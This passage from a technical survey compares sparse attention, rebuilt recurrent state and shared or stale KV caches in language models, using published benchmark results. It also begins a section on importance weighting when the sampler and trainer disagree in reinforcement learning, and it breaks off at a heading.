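In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding sparsity to a trained model moves it away from the optimisation path it followed in training. They cite a finding that the top 20 per cent of tokens cover only 70 per cent of the attention. They also doubt the savings, since many post-hoc methods speed up only prefill or only decode. If several query heads share keys and values but each picks its own tokens, the server has to load every token that any of them picked, which could be as many as 16,384 when 16 heads choose 1,024 each.

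Their own design has three branches, each with its own keys and values:

- The compression branch turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one summary entry, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens, and attends to all the summaries.
- The selection branch uses the attention weights on those summaries to rank blocks of 64 tokens, and reads 16 blocks in full. The first block and two recent ones always have a place.
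- The window branch reads the last 512 tokens.

Learned gates then weight the three outputs. In a text of 32,768 tokens, a query reads about 3,584 entries, or about a ninth of the text's length: 2,048 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. Selecting blocks needs no separate loss, because the weights that rank the blocks also shape the compression branch's output. *HySparse* (2026) points out that this training signal is indirect, since the model gets no feedback on whether it selected the right tokens.

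Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion weights each on about 270 billion tokens, one with this design and one with full attention. The sparse model averaged 0.456 on nine general tests, against 0.443 for the full-attention model. On LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents, it scored 0.469 against 0.437. After further training on mathematical reasoning, it solved 12.1 per cent of AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 tokens, against 4.6 per cent, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. The difference is about two of the 30 problems.

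They also restricted the full-attention model after training, letting each query read only 2,560 tokens. Quest, which estimates the importance of each block of tokens, lowered the LongBench score from 0.437 to 0.392. An impractical method that computed every attention score and kept the highest-scoring tokens reached 0.423. About two thirds of the drop with Quest therefore came from choosing the wrong tokens, and a better search could recover that part without retraining.

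The sparse model's lead over full attention may come mostly from its gates rather than its sparsity. Qiu and others later attributed such gains to the gates. Native Sparse Attention no longer had a clear lead over full attention in a comparison, described below, that gave every model gates.

### Converting a finished model

Training from scratch is expensive, and DeepSeek took a different route for a production model later in 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company started from a finished version of V3.1 and added an indexer that scores each earlier token s for the query at position t:

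Iₜ,ₛ = Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ · max(0, qₜ,ⱼ·kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small indexer heads, whose queries q, keys k and weights w are separate from those of the main attention.

DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens, with full attention on and the rest of the model frozen. The indexer was trained to match the main attention's weights, summed over heads and rescaled to add up to one. Suppose two heads give three tokens the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the target is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If a softmax over the indexer's scores gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the gradient of the KL loss with respect to those scores is (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3), so the update raises the first two scores and lowers the third.

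In the next stage, each query read only its 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, and DeepSeek trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. As in MiniMax's method, the indexer now learned only from the selected tokens. If the indexer in the example keeps two tokens, it keeps the first and third and wrongly skips the second. The target for the two kept tokens is (0.83, 0.17), but the indexer gives (0.5, 0.5), so training lowers the third token's score. Once that score drops below the second token's, the second token replaces the third, so a wrongly skipped token can be selected without any direct correction to its own score.

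*SAS* (2026) tested whether this indirect route is good enough, using a trained block selector on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Learning from selected blocks alone was slower at first. With 2,048 tokens per query, the final scores matched those from learning from all blocks, for example 93.5 against 93.0 per cent on MATH500 for the smallest model. With 1,024 tokens, the scores from selected blocks were lower in all six comparisons, by up to 2.5 points, though each gap was within one standard deviation.

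DeepSeek reports that the converted model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and received a similar rating from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. In an outside evaluation on AA-LCR, it scored four points higher. These results make a large drop in performance unlikely, but they do not isolate the effect of sparse attention, because the converted model was also trained on nearly a trillion more tokens. A fair control would be the old model with the same extra training and full attention.

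*MiniMax Sparse Attention* compares sparse and full attention in models with 109 billion weights, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. The sparse model, which reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens, matched the full-attention model on the benchmarks. Converting a full-attention checkpoint to sparse attention through continued training also caused almost no loss in performance.

### Crossing training with serving

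Shen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, tested all four combinations of sparse and full attention in training and serving, including the two mixed cases needed to reveal a mismatch. They trained models with about a billion weights on 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. For sparse attention they used MoBA, which ranks blocks by their average key, and let each query read 16 blocks of 16 tokens.

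They also trained a model of their own design, SSA (Sparse Sparse Attention), which uses full attention in a random half of the training steps and sparse attention in the other half. At every step, each layer also computes the output it would have produced in the other mode, and an extra loss penalizes the difference between the two outputs.

| Trained with | Served with | Perplexity | Common sense (%) | Fact retrieval (%) | LongBench |
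|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 15.13 | 60.0 | 98.1 | 18.97 |
| Full | Sparse | 17.05 | 59.6 | 18.5 | 14.96 |
| Sparse | Full | 16.68 | 58.9 | 44.7 | 14.47 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 16.54 | 58.7 | 31.3 | 17.17 |
| Both (SSA) | Full | 15.28 | 60.4 | 92.6 | 19.55 |
| Both (SSA) | Sparse | 15.96 | 60.3 | 33.8 | 18.25 |

The retrieval column averages tests in which the model must find one planted fact in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For this column and LongBench, each model was trained on another 10 billion tokens of longer texts. The common-sense questions are mostly shorter than 1,024 tokens, so they barely test the restriction.

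The logarithms of the perplexities are losses, which can be split as in the section on theory. Serving the full-attention model sparsely adds 0.119 to its loss. Sparse training recovers 0.030 of that increase, a quarter, while SSA recovers 0.066, more than half, with the same number of tokens read. The sparse training result alone would suggest that most of the increase is unavoidable. As with the better rounding grids in QUASAR, a weak training method can make an avoidable increase look unavoidable.

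With a larger budget of 1,024 tokens, the perplexity result reverses. The full-attention model served sparsely reaches 15.67, against 16.02 for the sparse-trained model. A model that minimised the loss under sparse attention could not have the higher perplexity here, so MoBA's training must have fallen short of that minimum. Sparse training still helped on long texts at this budget, scoring 39.3 against 24.6 per cent on retrieval and 18.68 against 16.84 on LongBench. Perplexity depends mostly on nearby words, which both models can read.

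Retrieval was poor at the longest lengths, however the models were trained. With 256 tokens per query, all the models found at most 5 per cent of the facts in texts of 32,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues' much larger model found every planted fact in texts of 64,000 tokens, but it read several thousand entries per query, including summaries of the whole text. The scores in the table come from small models and apparently from one training run each, so differences of a point or less may not mean much.

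### Concentration of attention

Skipping tokens should do less harm when a model concentrates its attention on fewer of them, but Shen and colleagues found that sparse training with MoBA spread attention more widely. They ran each model with full attention and measured the share of attention weight on the blocks that the sparse search would have chosen. This share was 64 per cent for the full-attention model, 53 per cent for the MoBA-trained model and 71 per cent for SSA. In texts of 32,000 tokens, the shares were 51, 42 and 71 per cent.

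They explain this by competition between tokens. Full attention divides a fixed total weight among all tokens, so raising one token's weight lowers the others, and training can push the weights of irrelevant tokens towards zero. Sparse training leaves skipped tokens out of this division, so nothing pushes their scores down. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 8 and 10,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. If the server switches to full attention, the relevant token gets only 23 per cent of the weight. If training had lowered the irrelevant tokens' scores to −3, the relevant token would get 86 per cent.

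Even so, switching between the two modes changed the output of the sparse-trained model less (a KL divergence of 0.102 at the final layer) than that of the full-attention model (0.149). As in the formula for skipped tokens, the error depends on the tokens' content as well as their weight.

*SpargeAttention2* (2026) reports that attention did become more concentrated after sparse training. It fine-tuned an already trained diffusion model, which generates images or video by removing noise, while Shen and colleagues trained from scratch. The difference in model type or in starting point could explain the disagreement, so sparse training does not have one fixed effect on concentration.

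### Serving a sparse-trained model with full attention

Switching the sparse-trained MoBA model to full attention raised its perplexity from 16.54 to 16.68, even though it could then read every token. Perplexity was lowest, at 16.36, when each query read 512 tokens, twice the number used in training, and rose steadily beyond that. Full attention also lowered the model's LongBench score from 17.17 to 14.47, and its score on one of the benchmark's tasks, summarising meetings, from 19.15 to 4.96. It made planted facts easier to find in texts of up to 8,000 tokens but harder at 16,000, where the success rate fell from 12.4 to 5.4 per cent. This fits the competition explanation, since a longer text brings back more tokens whose attention scores training never lowered.

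The effect of switching a trained Native Sparse Attention model to full attention depends on which branches are switched. When Shen and colleagues switched only the selection branch, perplexity improved slightly, from 16.02 to 15.86, but when they switched all three branches, it rose to 191.3. During training, the window branch had received only recent tokens and the compression branch only summaries, so full attention gave both of them inputs unlike any they were trained on.

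*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves et al., 2026) reports a better result with a method that doesn't fix k, the number of blocks the layer reads. It turns block scores into weights with a function that sets low scores to exactly zero. In the simplest version of that function, scores of (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) give weights of (0.55, 0.45, 0), so the layer reads two blocks, while scores of (3.0, 1.5, 1.0) give (1, 0, 0), so it reads one. The weights also change smoothly with the scores of the selected blocks, so the ordinary prediction loss can train the block selection.

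Huang and colleagues trained models with sparse attention and then served them with full attention. At 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, these models matched or beat full-attention models on most averages of HELMET, a long-context benchmark. They had added sparse attention during continued training, so the models had already learned to suppress irrelevant tokens across the whole text. This probably matters more than the choice of function, though no experiment separates their effects.

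SSA alternates between full and sparse attention during training so that the model can use either, but alternating is not enough. In smaller models with 300 million weights, Shen and colleagues removed the loss that pulls the two outputs together, and average accuracy fell from 49.7 to 48.4 per cent, below the 48.8 per cent of plain sparse training. Training broke down when the loss pulled only one output toward the other. The full method took about 17 per cent more training time than MoBA.

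### Post-hoc methods on long prompts

Post-hoc methods do much better in fully trained models of a practical size than in the billion-parameter models above. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compares five of them on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and counting tasks, with texts of 32,000 tokens. Full attention averages 89.7. The best post-hoc method, RazorAttention, averages 88.7, three others average between 83 and 84, and Quest averages 79.0. Some of the methods save work in prefill and others in decode, so these scores do not compare them at equal amounts of work.

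The averages hide large failures on particular tasks. When the model has to find one entry among many similar ones, it scores 99.7 with full attention and 70.7 with a method called MInference. FlexPrefill does well on that task but drops from 98.9 to 60.3 when one entry has several values and the model must list them all. An operator who tested only whether the model could find a single planted fact, where every method scores above 90, would miss both problems.

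*Full Attention Strikes Back* also converts the model with a short training run, about a hundred steps according to its title. With a fixed number of tokens per query, the converted model averages 84.4 and scores only 65.5 on the task with similar entries. When it instead reads as many tokens as it needs to cover a set share of the attention, it averages 90.0 and scores 99.6 on the same task. For this model, letting the number of tokens vary mattered more than whether the method was trained.

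### Long answers

Because errors build up during decoding, long reasoning is a harder test than a long prompt with a short answer. *HySparse* gives this build-up as a main reason for training with sparsity enabled. One consequence is longer answers. In *Lil* (2026), widely used post-hoc methods made answers on reasoning tasks up to 90 per cent longer than with full attention, because the model generated more text to make up for lost information.

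Longer answers can cancel the compute saved on each token. If a method cuts compute per token to 60 per cent of the original but makes the answer 1.9 times as long, the whole answer takes 14 per cent more compute. With that increase in length, a method saves compute only if it cuts compute per token to below 53 per cent. A benchmark that reports only accuracy and speed per token doesn't measure the effect of longer answers on total compute.

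Training the search does not remove the problem. *SAS* found that when its trained selector dropped context, reasoning also became longer and ran into the length limit more often. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the 4-billion-weight model's score from 50.4 to 54.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Yuan and colleagues' sparse model did better than full attention on AIME, but they did not test post-hoc methods on reasoning, so their result does not show how much of the advantage came from avoiding a mismatch.

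### When retraining adds little

Training helps most when the restriction is severe. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on LongBench v2 with indexers that used less compute, at several levels of reduction, with and without distillation. At the most extreme level, labelled 1/32, the score fell by 29.8 points without distillation and by 5.2 with it. At 1/8 the corresponding changes were −0.4 and +0.4 points, both well within the margin of error, so there was no measurable loss on this test for distillation to recover.

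*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) argues for leaving the model's weights unchanged. Its method lets queries read about a sixteenth of the prompt, or roughly 32,000 tokens of a 512,000-token prompt. On RULER tasks, the model with 35 billion weights performed close to full attention at lengths up to a million tokens. The model with 4 billion weights lost more when it had to find one entry among many similar ones, especially at a million tokens. On MRCR, which asks for a particular one of several nearly identical passages, both models fell behind full attention at 512,000 tokens. A short round of distillation did not consistently help.

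Prefill ran only 1.5 to 2 times as fast for prompts of 256,000 tokens or more, because the rest of the model still took about half the time. Using a smaller model is another way to gain speed, but a 2-billion-weight model with full attention scored lower on the RULER tasks than the sparse 4-billion-weight model at every length tested, and its prefill time was similar at 512,000 tokens.

Leaving the weights unchanged also keeps the reference computation, full attention, available. An operator can use sparse attention for most requests and full attention for those that depend on finding one clause among many similar ones. With a model like Shen and colleagues' MoBA version, however, switching to full attention could make it harder for the model to use a long document.

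## Experiments on reconstructed and shared model state

Sparse attention leaves the skipped entries in memory, where a later query can still read them. Servers also delete state, and then have to rebuild it or use state that the model computed in other circumstances. DeepSeek's bounded replay of sliding-window layers is one example. Other researchers have tried something similar with recurrent state, mostly in models not trained for it. One group shared caches between the passes of a looped model, both with and without training for it, so its results show what the training adds.

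### Why a recurrent state cannot be wound back

To take a KV cache back to an earlier point in the text, the server deletes the entries after that point. A recurrent layer has no entries to delete. In Mamba-2, a common design, the state is a matrix, and each token t changes it by

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ.

The layer computes a decay αₜ between 0 and 1, a value vₜ and a key kₜ from each token. It multiplies the state by αₜ, then adds the product of vₜ and kₜ.

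Suppose the state is a single number, the layer keeps 90 per cent of it at each token, and the first three tokens add 5, 2 and 1. The state is then 5, 6.5 and 6.85. A server can't recover the 6.5 from the 6.85 alone. If it had kept the third token's decay and contribution, it could compute (6.85 − 1) / 0.9 = 6.5, but each division enlarges any rounding error, which would be about 38,000 times as large after 100 steps back. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, is even harder to reverse because it erases part of what the state held under a key, and sometimes nearly all of it, before writing a new value there.

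Working forwards is easier. Wang and Wang (2026), in *FrontierReplay*, write the state h tokens after position c as

S(c + h) = γ S(c) + (the contributions of the h tokens, each faded by the tokens after it),

where γ is the product of the h tokens' decays. An exact rebuild needs the earlier state S(c) and the layer's inputs since then. An approximate rebuild drops the term γ S(c) and starts from zero. In the example, a server that starts at the second token gets 2.8 instead of 6.85, because the 4.05 that remains of the first token's contribution is missing. Forty tokens later only 0.06 of that contribution would be left, so leaving it out would hardly matter.

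*DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimated typical decay rates from the weights of three models and found that they differ widely. The median unit of the state (a head or a single channel, depending on the design) keeps 47.1 per cent of its content at each token in Kimi-Linear, 94.2 per cent in Kimi-K3 and 96.9 per cent in Qwen3-Next, so a contribution shrinks to a thousandth of its size after 9, 116 and 219 tokens respectively. Units within one model also differ widely, so no single replay length suits the whole state.

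### Rebuilding the state from a sample of tokens

Liu and colleagues propose SuffixReplay, which rebuilds the recurrent state starting from zero, without further training the model. During the original prefill, the server saves the vectors that enter each group of recurrent layers, but only for the last four tokens of every 64. When a later request branches off from the text, the server feeds the most recent saved vectors through each group. Because every group starts from its own saved vectors, an error in one group's state does not affect how the next group's state is rebuilt. For Qwen3.5-4B, the saved vectors average 2.2 KiB per token of text, compared with 6.1 KiB for saving a complete copy of the state every 8,192 tokens. The full-attention layers keep their exact cache.

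Liu and colleagues tested three models on LongBench and RULER. The table gives the scores after replay as a percentage of the scores after a complete prefill. The last column is for a task in which the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens replayed | LongBench questions | RULER average | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
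| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 16 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 41.1 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 128 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 71.1 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 512 | 95.9 | 91.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 100 | 99.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |

The two Qwen models lose little even with 16 tokens, but OLMo needs 512 to keep more than 90 per cent on both averages. The published RULER averages match the individual results only if variable tracking is left out. With all eleven results included, OLMo's RULER average would fall from 83.7 to 72.2 at 16 tokens, but only from 91.4 to 91.1 at 512.

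The server saves four tokens in every 64, so the 512 tokens it replays are spread over the last 8,192, which is most or all of an 8,000-token text. OLMo still lost between 8 and 10 per cent on the RULER tasks of that length. Forgetting the distant past can explain little of this loss, so most of it probably comes from the skipped tokens and from errors that build up within a group of layers. Skipping tokens also makes old content fade too slowly, unless the software corrects for this. A head that keeps 99 per cent of its state at each token would keep 53 per cent over 64 tokens, but it keeps 96 per cent over the four that the server replays.

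Decay is one reason the Qwen models cope so well, and their full-attention layers are another. Yu and colleagues erased the entire recurrent state of Qwen3-Next and Kimi-Linear after each model had read a text, then asked for a fact planted in it. The models still answered correctly in 99 and 100 per cent of cases. When the researchers erased the full-attention layers' cache instead, both models scored zero. A simple retrieval test on a hybrid model is therefore a very poor measure of the quality of a rebuilt state, because the model can find the fact without that state.

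### Storing only the long memories

Yu and colleagues' method, DASC, uses the differences in decay to decide what to store. It estimates from the weights how many tokens each unit of the state takes to decay, and stores only the units that take longer than a chosen cutoff. When a request reuses the text, the server loads those units exactly and either sets the others to zero or refreshes them by replaying a short suffix. SuffixReplay is least accurate for slowly decaying units, which DASC preserves.

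With a cutoff of 16 tokens and no replay, Kimi-Linear stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its normal score on all six end tasks, and the same memory held 2.64 times as many saved states. For Qwen3-Next, it held only 1.10 times as many, because the model forgets more slowly and its design allows DASC to drop only whole heads.

A control experiment shows that the choice of units matters. For the same cutoffs, Yu and colleagues also dropped equal numbers of units at random, using five random selections. On AIME 2026, Kimi-Linear scored 60.7 per cent with the full state, 60.3 per cent when DASC chose the units and 56.3 per cent on average when they were chosen at random. DASC beat the random average in all 15 such comparisons on reasoning tasks for Kimi-Linear. The results for Qwen3-Next were mixed, so its small losses are weak evidence for ranking units by decay.

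Higher cutoffs save more memory but hurt accuracy more. At a cutoff of 1,024 tokens, Kimi-Linear's RULER score fell by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-Next's average stayed within 0.01 of normal, but on one task with several similar keys its score at 16,000 tokens fell from 1.00 to 0.87. Replay recovered much of the loss on other tests. Over the range of cutoffs tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Kimi-Linear scored 60.2 to 66.9 per cent with zeros and 66.6 to 68.0 per cent with a replayed suffix, against 67.5 per cent with the full state. Replay takes time, though, and the settings Yu and colleagues recommend for speed use zeros. These settings shortened the average wait for the first token by 16 to 42 per cent.

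### Exact recovery at predictable points

The server does not need the approximation if it already has an exact state at the point where the next request branches off. Wang and Wang examined records of chats, agent sessions, questions about documents and search through alternative solutions. Between 79 and 100 per cent of the reusable tokens were in prefixes that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn, which the server can identify before the next request arrives.

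Saving the state at the boundary is awkward because a prefill exposes only the state after its last token. A server can stop at the boundary, save the state and continue, but in Wang and Wang's tests this increased the number of prefill steps by 44 to 86 per cent on three of the four kinds of work. Their system, FrontierReplay, lets the prefill run without stopping and logs the inputs to the recurrent layers for up to 1,024 tokens before the boundary. It then starts from an exact earlier state and repeats only the recurrence. This takes 6 to 37 times less work per token than running the whole model, because it skips attention and the other large operations. The system also rounds the state at the same positions as the original pass, and the result was identical to the last bit.

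Wang and Wang compared FrontierReplay with their own version of SuffixReplay, since Liu and colleagues had not released their code. On Qwen3.5-9B, FrontierReplay produced the same tokens as ordinary serving in 92 per cent of answers, compared with 33 per cent for SuffixReplay. FrontierReplay's other answers differed only where two tokens were almost tied and the order of additions determined which was chosen. In variable tracking over 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, SuffixReplay also lost 13 to 17 per cent of the model's normal accuracy, even when it replayed 512 tokens.

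That is much worse than the 1.3 per cent loss Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-4B in variable tracking at 32,000 tokens, with only 128 tokens replayed. The larger model may be more sensitive, the test questions may have been harder, or the reimplementation may have a fault. Each group also has an interest in its own method. Until someone runs the original code on both models, operators have good reason to test long chains of reasoning before relying on Liu and colleagues' result.

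FrontierReplay, the exact method, was no slower overall than SuffixReplay. At high load it served about as many requests on time for chats and agent sessions, and 54 per cent more for questions about documents. For those questions, SuffixReplay has to rebuild a state at every reuse, while FrontierReplay copies one that is ready.

SuffixReplay still has an advantage when a branch begins somewhere unexpected, such as the middle of an old message. It can resume at any multiple of 64 tokens, while an exact system has to go back to its last saved state. When the cached texts no longer fitted on the processor, SuffixReplay also handled 2.3 to 4.3 times as many requests as SGLang's standard cache. But much of that gain came from a limit in SGLang, which cannot move its saved states from the processor to main memory along with the KV cache. Wang and Wang mention another system, HiState, that moves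 exact states to disk.

Wang and Wang describe ReplaySSM, which uses the same arithmetic during decode. It keeps an older exact state together with the most recent inputs, so the server need not write out a new state at every token. This also makes it easy to undo tokens during speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the full model then accepts or rejects them. If the model rejects the last three, the server can drop their inputs and recompute the state from the older state and the remaining inputs.

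### Sharing a cache between passes

None of the experiments on recurrent state trained a model for the approximation. They show how well a model performs without such training, but not how much the training would help. The control that drops random units isolates the effect of which units are dropped, and the comparison with FrontierReplay isolates the effect of the approximation.

Licakova, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) did vary the training in *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Their models are looped, like Ouro-1.4B in the section on low precision. Running the same layers several times adds computation without adding weights, but six passes need six times the cache of one. The researchers therefore let some passes reuse the cache of an earlier one. In those passes, each layer computes a new query from the current vectors and compares it with the keys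 cached in the earlier pass.

They describe several rules for deciding which passes write to the cache:

- Every pass writes its own keys and values, as in an ordinary looped model.
- Only the first pass writes, and all the others read what it wrote.
- With a stride of s, every s-th pass writes, and the passes in between read the latest cache.
- A chosen set of passes, or a chosen set of layers, keeps separate caches while the rest share one.

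The reported comparisons use strides of 2 and 3. With six passes numbered 0 to 5, passes 0, 2 and 4 write to the cache at a stride of 2, and passes 0 and 3 write to it at a stride of 3. The models have 24 layers and 406 million weights, and the researchers trained each one from scratch on about 5 billion tokens. With 16 key-value heads of 64 channels and 2 bytes per number, a separate cache for each pass takes 576 KiB per token in total, compared with 288 KiB at a stride of 2 and 192 KiB at a stride of 3.

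Licakova and colleagues trained one model with separate caches and two with cache sharing in the forward pass, then served them under different rules. CORE is a composite score over many tests, SciQ consists of school-level science questions, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage.

| Trained with | Served with | Perplexity | CORE | SciQ (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
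|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Separate caches | 31.2 | 18.96 | 78.2 | 42.9 |
| Separate caches | Stride 2 | 83.9 | 14.48 | 61.1 | 38.5 |
| Separate caches | Stride 3 | 180.1 | 11.66 | 48.3 | 34.7 |
| Stride 2 | Stride 2 | 34.2 | 16.76 | 73.9 | 39.3 |
| Stride 2 | Stride 3 | 163.0 | 11.29 | 54.8 | 34.2 |
| Stride 3 | Stride 2 | 61.0 | 11.34 | 69.8 | 42.4 |
| Stride 3 | Stride 3 | 31.1 | 18.71 | 78.4 | 41.8 |
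| One pass, no loop | One cache | 36.0 | 14.95 | 71.3 | 36.9 |

When the looped model shared caches without being trained to, it lost its advantage over a plain model that runs its layers once, and its perplexity and CORE score were worse than the plain model's at either stride. After training with a stride of 3, the looped model performed about as well as it had with separate caches and used a third of the memory.

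The logarithms of the perplexities separate the two increases in loss described in the section on theory, the one due to mismatch and the one that remains after training with the approximation. Imposing a stride of 2 on the model trained with separate caches adds 0.99 to its loss, and training with that stride removes 0.90, about nine tenths of the increase. A stride of 3 adds 1.75, and training removes all of it. Mismatch therefore caused nearly all of the added loss in these models, whereas sparse training with MoBA recovered only a quarter of the loss that sparse serving had added.

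All the looped models have the same number of weights and were trained on the same amount of text, so extra training cannot explain the improvement, as it could in comparisons where only one model is trained further. The main weakness is that each result comes from a single training run. Stride 3 did better than stride 2 although it keeps fewer caches. This ranking is possible because neither schedule contains the other (pass 3 writes a cache only under stride 3), but it could also be luck. The gains from matched training at each stride are too large to dismiss as luck, at least for perplexity.

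The mixed rows show that the adaptation is specific to the training stride. When the stride-3 model is served with a stride of 2, more caches are kept. The model reads newer keys in three of the six passes and older ones in only one, yet perplexity almost doubles. Passes 2 to 5 all read keys from a different pass than in training. A cache closer to the original computation therefore does not help a model that has learned to work with another schedule. Licakova and colleagues did not serve the stride-trained models with separate caches, so the effect of turning sharing off entirely is unknown.

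The mathematical reasoning results add little to the comparison, because the best configuration got 2.4 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K right by majority vote over eight attempts. The memory measurements are also less clear than the calculation, because peak memory differed less between the two strides than between runs. The researchers could not run the version with six separate caches on this test.

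### Caches from another context or an older model

A server can also reuse state that the model computed in a different context. A company might cache each of its documents once, then join the caches of the documents relevant to a question. Liu and colleagues list several methods of this kind, including Prompt Cache and CacheBlend. CacheBlend can recompute a small selection of tokens to repair the joined cache.

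The error comes from missing attention between documents. Suppose one document defines "the Supplier" and the next sets out the Supplier's duties. In an ordinary prefill, the tokens of the second document attend to the definition, and their keys and values in the upper layers reflect it. If the server cached the documents separately, the second document's keys and values don't reflect the definition. The tokens of the user's question come after both documents and can still attend to both, so the model has to connect them while it processes the question. This case is easy to train for, like truncated state, because a trainer can simulate it exactly by blocking attention between the documents, and the gradients for everything else are ordinary.

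*CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies caches computed by an older version of the same model. DeepSeek uses such caches when it resumes interrupted answers during reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues updated an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. After each update, they compared answers from the old cache with answers from a fresh prefill.

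With Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several documents, the KL divergence between the model using an old cache and the model using a fresh one stayed below 0.007 for up to four updates after the old cache was made. It reached 3.75 after 32 updates. Those updates had raised the model's score from 7.1 to 16.4 per cent with a fresh cache, but it scored 7.0 per cent with the old one, so reusing the old cache erased the adapter's gain. The adapter changed the projection that produces the cached values, which is one of the most damaging places for an update.

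Cao and colleagues propose recomputing some of the layers under the current weights and keeping the old cache for the rest. They tested 72 combinations of update and training run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In 37, the old cache was good enough by their criteria. In 18, recomputing some of the affected layers was enough, and in the other 17 the server had to recompute them all. In 50 of the 72, the divergence rose at some point as they recomputed more layers. Errors from different layers can cancel, so correcting one layer may leave another layer's error uncancelled.

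### Scores and agreement

CacheReforge estimates how many layers to recompute after each update. On a further run of 32 updates to Qwen2.5-7B, it recomputed 5.4 per cent of the layers on average. Cao and colleagues measured task scores and how often the first token matched the fresh model's choice. On 2WikiMQA, another test that combines facts from several documents, the old cache scored 9.03 per cent, close to the fresh model's 9.40. Over this test and HotpotQA together, the first token differed in 15.5 per cent of cases with the old cache and 6 per cent with CacheReforge. CacheReforge scored 9.16 per cent on 2WikiMQA, a gain over the old cache that is too small to distinguish from noise on a test with such low scores.

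Two models can get the same task score while answering different questions correctly. If the fresh model and the approximate model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but have only 45 of those in common, 30 answers have switched between right and wrong with no change in the score. In an experiment on looped models, Licakova and colleagues served the stride-3 model with a stride of 2. Its HellaSwag score rose from 41.8 to 42.4 per cent, while its perplexity rose from 31 to 61. An operator who checked only HellaSwag would have seen a slight improvement and missed the severe mismatch.

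Low agreement can also overstate the harm. Wang and Wang count an answer as a mismatch if even one word differs, whether or not the meaning changes, so SuffixReplay's 67 per cent mismatch rate is not an error rate. The loss in variable tracking is better evidence of harm, because those questions have definite answers. For most other requests, someone would have to read the changed answers to know whether they are worse.

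## Reinforcement learning runs in which sampler and trainer differ

In the experiments so far, researchers chose to train a model one way and serve it another. In reinforcement learning, the two computations differ even when nobody intends it. The model learns from its own answers, and it needs so many that developers generate them with a fast serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, called the sampler. A separate program, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the weight updates and is called the trainer. Both load the same weights, yet they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, estimate that generating answers takes about 70 per cent of the training time. Developers therefore have good reason to speed up the sampler with quantisation, which widens the difference in probabilities.

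### The policy gradient and the importance weight

Let π be the trainer's distribution over answers, μ the sampler's, and R(y) the reward for an answer y, for example 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The aim is to raise the average reward of answers drawn from π. The slope of that average is the policy gradient,

g = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

REINFORCE, the simplest method, follows this slope directly. GRPO, a widely used alternative, uses the advantage, which compares each reward with the average reward for several answers to the same question. Both methods use answers sampled from μ, so without a correction the trainer averages over the wrong distribution.

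Suppose an answer is a single token, A or B, and both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, while the sampler gives A 0.6. The average update should be zero because the answers are equally good. However, each sampled A contributes 0.5 to the gradient for A's raw score and each sampled B contributes −0.5, so the average gradient is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The trainer makes A more likely only because the sampler produces it more often. The developer then copies the new weights into the sampler, and if it again gives A a higher probability than the trainer does, the drift continues. If both answers earned −1, the trainer would drift away from the sampler instead.

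The importance weight corrects for this by multiplying each answer's contribution by

ρ(y) = π(y) / μ(y).

In the example the weights are 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, and the average slope becomes zero.

For a long answer, the weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight after 1,000 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the answer has practically no influence. If every ratio is 1.01, the weight is about 21,000, and a single answer can determine the whole update. Trainers therefore usually cap the weight at a constant C, which gives truncated importance sampling:

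E[min(ρ(y), C) R(y) ∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from μ.

A masked version sets the weight to zero when it exceeds C. Either change limits the variance but brings back some bias.

Many trainers instead weight each token by its own ratio, which usually stays near 1. This corrects for the difference in how likely the sampler and trainer are to choose that token, but not for the difference in how likely they are to produce the text before it. Li and Liu (2025) show that the remaining bias can grow with the square of the answer's length, whereas the variance of exact weights for whole answers can grow exponentially. These are worst-case bounds, but they may help explain why long reasoning is harder to train on than short answers.

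### Causes of the difference

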